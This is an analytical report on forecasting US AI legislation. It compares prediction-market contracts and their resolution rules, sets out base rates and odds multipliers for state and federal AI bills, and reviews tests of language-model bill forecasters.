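By Le's calibration slope for Polymarket, a price of 30 cents would mean a chance of about 23%, and 13 cents about 6%. A law was unlikely at either price, and the difference between them is weak evidence. The price is best treated as the opinion of a few people who may not have checked the market for days.

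MEXC also gives the wrong deadline, the end of 2027. The contract covers only bills signed by the end of 2026. An extra year, with a new Congress that wants to regulate AI, would add much more than a few cents to the contract's price.

### What counts as an AI safety bill?

A federal law makes Polymarket's question resolve Yes if it does at least one of these things:

- forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems
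- limits how developers can train AI systems
- stops AI systems from being used for certain purposes
- requires human oversight of AI systems.

None of these has to make AI safer. A ban on AI in one kind of customer service would seem to qualify, but a law requiring AI developers to hire outside auditors and report incidents might not, even though those are the main duties in current frontier safety proposals. The contract on an "AI safety bill" could therefore resolve No even if Congress passed a major AI safety bill.

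Under RAND's question, a law instead counted if it explicitly targeted AI and created binding requirements, including transparency standards, so mandatory audits would almost certainly have qualified. Manifold's question, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, covers only preemption, but defines it broadly enough to include a law that penalises states for regulating AI or one that overrides only some state AI laws.

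The table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to the same events. The last three are hypothetical.

| Event | Polymarket, AI safety bill | RAND, AI regulation | Manifold, preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress sets up the Pentagon's AI committee | No | No | No |
| Trump orders lawsuits against state AI laws | No | No | No |
| A law makes AI developers hire auditors | Probably No | Yes | Only if it expressly overrides state AI laws |
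| A law bans one use of AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| A law denies broadband money to states that regulate AI | No | Probably No | Yes |

An average of these three prices would have no clear meaning, even though all three questions seem to be about whether Washington will act on AI. Differences in their rules can also affect whether a particular law counts. The Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025, bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. RAND's background notes stated in advance that the act doesn't directly regulate AI systems. Polymarket's rules didn't mention the act, and a trader could have argued that a ban on publishing certain AI-made images stops AI from being used for a certain purpose. Polymarket's question resolved No, but this ambiguity gave traders who read the rules closely a reason to pay a few cents for Yes.

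Manifold's price of 38% dates from November 2025, when Republicans were trying to put preemption into the defence bill. The question had 725 units of play money behind it, less than the 1,000 the site offered new users. Its broad wording explains part of the high price, since even the floor preemption in the revised FRONTIER Act would probably count.

### The data-centre contract

MEXC compared the 13% for a safety bill with a price of about 93% on another Polymarket question, whether an AI data-centre moratorium would pass before 2027. It concluded that traders expected Washington to act on energy much sooner than on safety.

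In fact, the contract resolves Yes if a bill stopping new AI data centres passes into law "anywhere in the United States", according to the rules in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, so a state law would be enough. The rules don't specify whether a county ordinance is a "bill", but counties and towns had enacted most of the existing restrictions, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. If local bans clearly counted, the price should have been close to 100%. The few cents by which it fell short may reflect doubt about how the people judging the question would interpret "bill".

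A narrower question on Kalshi shows how much the wording affected Polymarket's price. In June 2026 Kalshi's price for any state enacting a data-centre moratorium that year was 54%, according to Coinrithm, a site that lists prices from several markets. Any state law that met the terms of Kalshi's question should also meet Polymarket's. To reach Polymarket's 93%, traders would have to believe there was an 85% chance that some other ban would count if no state acted (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.85 ≈ 0.93). Since Congress was very unlikely to pass one, nearly all of that 85% must have come from local bans. The calculation is rough because the two prices come from slightly different dates and both markets were small. Most of the trades that Struct recorded on Polymarket's question in mid-May were under $100.

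Events in New York then tested the rest of the wording. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026) announced on 5 June that the legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead, Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*. Her order covers projects above 50 megawatts. She hadn't signed the legislature's bill, which her office called complicated, according to Quartz (2026).

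An executive order is not a bill that has passed into law, so it shouldn't satisfy the contract. But Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that Hochul had signed the bill. Polymarket's rules rely mainly on official information but also allow for "a consensus of credible reporting", so traders could cite a mistaken news story in a dispute. A forecaster who correctly predicted in June that New York would stop large data centres could still have lost the bet.

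### Who decides the answer

At Kalshi, a staff member judges whether an event meets the rules. Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote on the answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit money to those on the winning side. Astral Codex Ten explains that this rewards people for guessing how others will vote, which usually means voting for the truth.

Votes to settle disputed markets can go wrong. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States argued that an earlier, failed agreement should count as a Yes. With two minutes left to vote, Polymarket's staff recommended No, then saw that Yes was going to win and changed their recommendation. Astral Codex Ten calls this the only real breakdown among its examples and attributes the others to ambiguous rules.

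Market questions about whether a bill became law are easier to settle than most, because an official record shows whether a president signed it. Deciding what a law does is harder because it requires interpreting the text. Forecasters can reduce this difficulty by favoring questions about a named bill, but those questions miss cases where a policy demand passes as part of another bill.

Expert predictions can have the same problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted in 2025 that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* counts the first half as resolved, but notes that the order starts lawsuits rather than banning anything. The prediction combined two events and came without a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score.

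### Do markets beat the base rate?

On political questions in general, they clearly do. Le splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − sorting

Kalshi's political contracts had a Brier score of 0.119, about half the score from giving every event the base rate. That base-rate score, called uncertainty, is 0.242, which is the Brier score minus miscalibration (0.024) plus sorting (0.147). Sorting measures how well prices separate the events that happen from those that don't. Perfectly calibrated prices would have scored about 0.095.

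Politics had the worst calibration of the six subjects Le studied but the best Brier score, because political prices were so good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The data include trades made in the last hours before an outcome, when much of the news was already out, so prices from months earlier would score less well.

These results don't carry over directly to bills. About 40% of Kalshi's political questions resolved Yes, so the base rate was a poor forecast and easy to beat. State AI bills pass far less often, and forecasting their base rate every time scores about 0.10, which is better than the 0.119 that Kalshi's prices scored on political questions. For federal bills, a constant forecast of 3.6% scores about 0.035. A market on bills has to beat those scores to be useful, and two resolved questions are too few to tell whether it does.

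Choosing the right base rate is also harder for these questions than for a single bill. Many different bills could satisfy "US enacts AI safety bill", so a Yes is more likely than the passage of any one of them. Markets also tend to list proposals that are in the news, and those probably pass more often than the average bill. The closest precedent for Polymarket's 2026 question is its 2025 version with the same four conditions, which resolved No.

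On average, the forecast closer to the true probability gets the better Brier score. The midpoint between the market's 30% in May 2026 and a base rate of, say, 3% is 16.5%, so the market was the better guide only if the true chance of a qualifying law was above 16.5%. When the price fell to 13 cents, that threshold dropped to 8%.

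## How can the signals be combined into a probability for one bill?

A forecaster can combine the signals by converting a base rate into odds and multiplying them by a factor for each further piece of evidence. The available factors come from studies of other kinds of bill, and the choice of base rate usually affects the result more than all the evidence about the bill's supporters.

### The steps and their rough sizes

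| Step | Signal | Rough effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base rate for the bill's class and stage | Sets the starting odds |
| 2 | Sponsor and majority | Up to 12 times, for committee consideration in Congress, between the worst-placed and best-placed sponsors |
| 3 | Opposition | One opposing lobbyist offsets about three and a half supporting ones |
| 4 | Breadth of support | About 1.2 times across the whole scale in California, and often nothing |
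| 5 | Net support | 1.01 to 1.03 times per organisation |
| 6 | The executive's stance | About a fifth, if the administration opposes the bill |
| 7 | Market price | Averaged with the forecaster's own estimate |

Each step should add only information that the earlier steps left out. For example, net support already subtracts opponents, so a forecaster who lowered the estimate in step 3 because of opposition should count only supporters in step 5.

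The class in step 1 has to be narrow enough that its bills resemble the one being forecast, but large enough to give a stable rate. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorted 386 state bills from 2025 into three themes. By October, 44 (38.6%) of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", which mostly set up good practice inside government, had passed. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills that protect individuals.

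A class rate will be too low if it divides a narrow count of laws by a broad count of bills. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* cites an early MultiState count in which 26 of 1,136 state AI bills became laws that directly regulated AI companies in 2025. That is 2.3%, well below the 5% to 10% rate for bills that proposed such rules.

Leaving out pending bills also makes the pass rate look too high. Only 50 of the 114 governance bills had a final outcome by October, and 44 of those had passed. Counting only those 50 gives a pass rate of 88%, mostly because legislatures pass bills on a particular day but often let others die without a vote, so failures take longer to show up.

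In steps 2 to 6, the multiplier should compare the bill with a typical member of its class. Published odds ratios usually compare bills that have a feature with bills that don't. Suppose half of all bills have a well-placed sponsor, and such a sponsor triples the odds. If 11.6% of all bills pass, the pass rate is about 17% for the half with a well-placed sponsor and 6% for the rest. The correct multiplier for a well-placed sponsor is then about 1.5, not 3, because the base rate already includes many bills with well-placed sponsors.

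The governor's stance affects a new bill less than one that has already passed, because most new bills never reach a governor. In 2025, governors signed about 81% of the industry-related AI bills that reached them. If 11.6% of new bills become law, about 14.3% reach a governor, so even if the governor were certain to sign, a new bill's chance would rise only to 14.3%. If the governor's opposition cuts the odds of signing to a fifth, as executive opposition cut a side's odds in the federal study, the chance falls to about 6.6%. This calculation doesn't account for governors helping or blocking bills earlier, as Lamont did in Connecticut.

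A governor's party is a poor substitute for a statement about the bill. The supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* reports a model of how far state AI bills advance, in which the governor's party alone had no clear effect. Democratic control of the whole state government had a coefficient of 0.834, which multiplies the odds of getting further by about 2.3, but the margin of error just includes no effect.

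The market price comes last because traders may already have used the other signals. A forecaster can average the two estimates on the odds scale, where w is the weight given to the market:

Combined odds = (own odds)^(1 − w) × (market odds)^w

The market price should get little weight if the market is thin or its resolution criteria don't match the question. Crowd forecasts made without money can be treated the same way. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) collected forecasts on whether the RAISE Act, which both chambers had passed, would become law by early February 2026. At one point the crowd gave it a 58.8% chance, up almost 28 points in a day. About 80% of AI bills that had reached a governor that year became law, so weighting the two figures equally would have given about 70%.

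Governor Hochul signed the bill in December. The Brier score was 0.04 for the base rate, 0.09 for the average and 0.17 for the crowd. One bill isn't enough to show that base rates beat crowds. But a forecast that moves 28 points in a day probably reflects few people or sudden news, and a forecaster should find out which before giving it much weight.

### An illustrative bill

A hypothetical state AI bill has twenty more net supporters than usual for its class, a coalition diversity 0.4 above the usual level and ten more entries in the lobbying register. The odds ratios come from the California studies of letters and lobbying. The example leaves out the sponsor, the governor and the market.

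| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for state AI bills, 2025 | | 0.131 | 11.6% |
| Twenty extra net supporters | 1.02²⁰ = 1.49 | 0.195 | 16.3% |
| 0.4 more diversity | 1.22^0.4 = 1.08 | 0.211 | 17.4% |
| Ten extra lobbying entries | 0.89¹⁰ = 0.31 | 0.066 | 6.2% |

The letters raise the estimate by about six percentage points, mostly because of the number of supporters. The lobbying entries then cut it to about half its starting value. At these ratios, 59 extra supporters would cancel ten extra lobbying entries.

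The next table repeats the calculation with other base rates. The federal rate comes from *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which found 558 bills with AI-related titles in the Congresses since 2015, of which 14 became law.

| Starting class | Base rate | With letters | With letters and lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI bills since 2015 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
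| State bills that regulate companies (low estimate) | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| All state AI bills, 2025, industry count | 11.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| All state AI bills, 2025, Vanderbilt count | 20.6% | 29.4% | 11.5% |
| State bills on responsible governance | 38.6% | 50.3% | 24.0% |

The starting odds in the last row are 24 times those in the first. The lobbying entries change the odds by a factor of 3.2, the supporters by 1.5 and the diversity by 1.08. Starting from the Vanderbilt list of state bills, which the Consumer Federation of America used, doubles the odds compared with the industry's count for the same year, while all the letters together multiply them by 1.6. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* gives a third rate for state bills, 175 laws from 1,116 bills between 2020 and 2025, or 15.7%.

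### Why the 6% is unreliable

The lobbying multiplier changes the result most, but it is the weakest part of the example. The ratio of 0.89 averages over lobbyists on both sides, and it produces implausible forecasts for heavily lobbied bills. Forty extra lobbying entries would reduce the 11.6% in the example to about 0.1%. In the model by Cohen and colleagues, bills that nobody lobbied on cleared committee more than 80% of the time, and bills with 50 or more entries had almost no chance. But legislators have passed AI bills that companies fought hard, such as the RAISE Act, so the ratio can't hold for every contested bill.

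A forecaster can partly work out which side the lobbying is on. Cohen and colleagues compared the types of organisation that lobbied on each bill with the types that wrote letters of support. If most of the lobbyists work for businesses and most of the letters come from citizen groups, the lobbying is probably against the bill. The lobbying organisations and the letter writers had the same mix of types on only 5% of the bills that had both, which the researchers take as a sign that supportive lobbying wasn't distorting their results.

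The lobbying multiplier also applies to committee passage and the letter multiplier to passage by both chambers, so neither applies directly to enactment. If 41% of bills reach the floor and 28% of those become law, about 11.6% of all bills become law. Ten extra lobbying entries would cut a bill's chance of reaching the floor to about 18% and its chance of becoming law to 5.0%. Applying the same ratio directly to the odds of becoming law would give 3.9%.

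Signals can also matter at one stage and not at another. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues modelled 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement between the parties mattered most for enactment. Agreement between the parties should therefore raise the estimate more for a bill that has reached the floor than for one waiting in committee.

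The signals overlap, so multiplying their ratios overstates how much they add together. Prominent bills, for example, attract both letters and lobbyists. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained models on the text of US bills to predict whether anyone had lobbied on them. The models were right 78% of the time, and 88% for heavily lobbied bills. A forecaster who already knows a bill's subject therefore learns less from a count of its lobbyists. Someone who starts from the low base rate for bills that regulate companies and then lowers the estimate for heavy lobbying may be counting the same difficulty twice.

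The California data end before 2021, the lobbying data cover only climate-related bills, and both studies used counts that can grow as a bill advances. Varying the inputs within the published ranges moves the chance from 4.8% to 20.6%. The low figure uses a factor of 1.01 per supporter, no effect of diversity and the full lobbying penalty. The high figure uses 1.03 per supporter, the highest estimate for diversity and no lobbying penalty.

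A forecaster who needs a single number would do better to drop the lobbying count unless it is known whether the lobbying was for or against the bill. Taking the square root of the multiplier for letters gives them half their usual weight, which roughly allows for the overlap. The example bill then has a chance of about 14%, not far above the base rate.

### A fair test on AI bills

Researchers could work out the multipliers by testing them on AI bills. They would first use search terms fixed in advance to list every AI bill introduced in a session, including those that got little attention. They would then merge companion bills and count any bill still pending at the end of the session as a failure.

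They would then save each signal on fixed dates, such as the day of introduction and the day before the first hearing. The saved record should include:

- the sponsors and committee
- the lists of supporters and opponents
- the lobbying reports filed by then
- any public statement by the governor
- any market price, with the market's resolution criteria.

Researchers could test the model on a later session, as Nay did with models of Congress. For AI, they could estimate the multipliers on the 2025–2026 sessions, publish the model, and then forecast the bills of 2027–2028. This would also test whether advocates have changed their behaviour, which a random split of bills from one session can't do.

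Researchers should compare a series of models, starting with one that uses only each state's base rate, then adding the bill's stage, its sponsor and committee, and finally the letters and lobbying. The improvement from the last step measures how much the coalition signals add to the forecast. Where a prediction market exists, researchers can compare it with the models on the same bills and dates.

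Forecasters should score each legislative stage separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is about 0.10 for a newly introduced state AI bill but 0.25 for a bill with a 53% chance after passing one chamber. If the stages are averaged together, a modest improvement on the uncertain bills can outweigh excellent forecasts on the new ones. Calibration alone isn't enough, since someone who gave each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them.

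The test needs a lot of bills. Suppose half of all bills have a 17.4% chance and the other half a 6.2% chance, the two probabilities from the worked example. Forecasting the average for every bill gives a Brier score of 0.104, and knowing each bill's true chance lowers it only to 0.101. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,000 independent bills to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. States introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025, but many were near-copies, and most states don't publish letters of support. A test in California alone would take several sessions.

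Researchers could run the same test on language models, once with the bill's text alone and once with the saved signals added. The test would need the precautions in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which poses each question as of a past date, lets the model search only an archive, and chooses dates after the model's training ends. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate in each category of question. The same comparison for bills would show whether a model's forecasts reflect more than the fact that most bills fail.

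### What researchers have tested so far

Nobody appears to have published a test that forecasts AI bills from letters, lobbying records and coalition breadth together. The closest work is PolicyCast, a dataset that Le and colleagues built from 1,260 AI policies. They asked language models for the probability that each of 99 bills would pass. The prompt contained a summary of the bill, the historical federal enactment rate and, in some runs, up to eight earlier events. It didn't list letters, lobbying or supporters.

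| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
| Only whether the bill was federal | 0.86 |
| The text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight model "agents" that discussed the bill | 0.96 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of enacted bills and the share of failed bills that a model predicted correctly. Language models reading the bill text did worse than a rule that looked only at whether the bill was in Congress. Earlier events improved the predictions, but only for the 36% of bills that had any on record. Many of those events came from analyses published after the bill's date, which may have revealed the outcome. The 0.96 is even less reliable, because 64% of the bills had been decided before the models' training ended. Le and colleagues say that the results aren't a fully controlled forecasting test.

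The scores would also look worse on a typical mix of AI bills, because 38 of the 99 bills in the test set passed, a far larger share than among AI bills generally. Suppose a model correctly classifies 89% of the bills that pass and 89% of those that fail. Among state AI bills, of which 11.6% pass, only about half of the bills it predicted would pass would become law. In Congress, where the pass rate is 2.5%, only about one in six would.

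*From Proposals to Enactment* describes a regression that uses 12 facts, such as the sponsor's party and the number of sponsors, to predict which AI bills stall in Congress. A random fifth of the bills were held out for testing. Only 4.23% of the bills had reached any final outcome. In another regression, on more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024, bills with larger coalitions and bills whose sponsor was aligned with the governor were more likely to pass. That is encouraging for the coalition signals, but a regression on past bills doesn't show how well those signals would forecast bills in the next session.

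Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis after the 2026 sessions. It uses state characteristics, such as income and the governor's party, so repeating it could improve the base rates in step 1 but wouldn't test letters or lobbying as signals.
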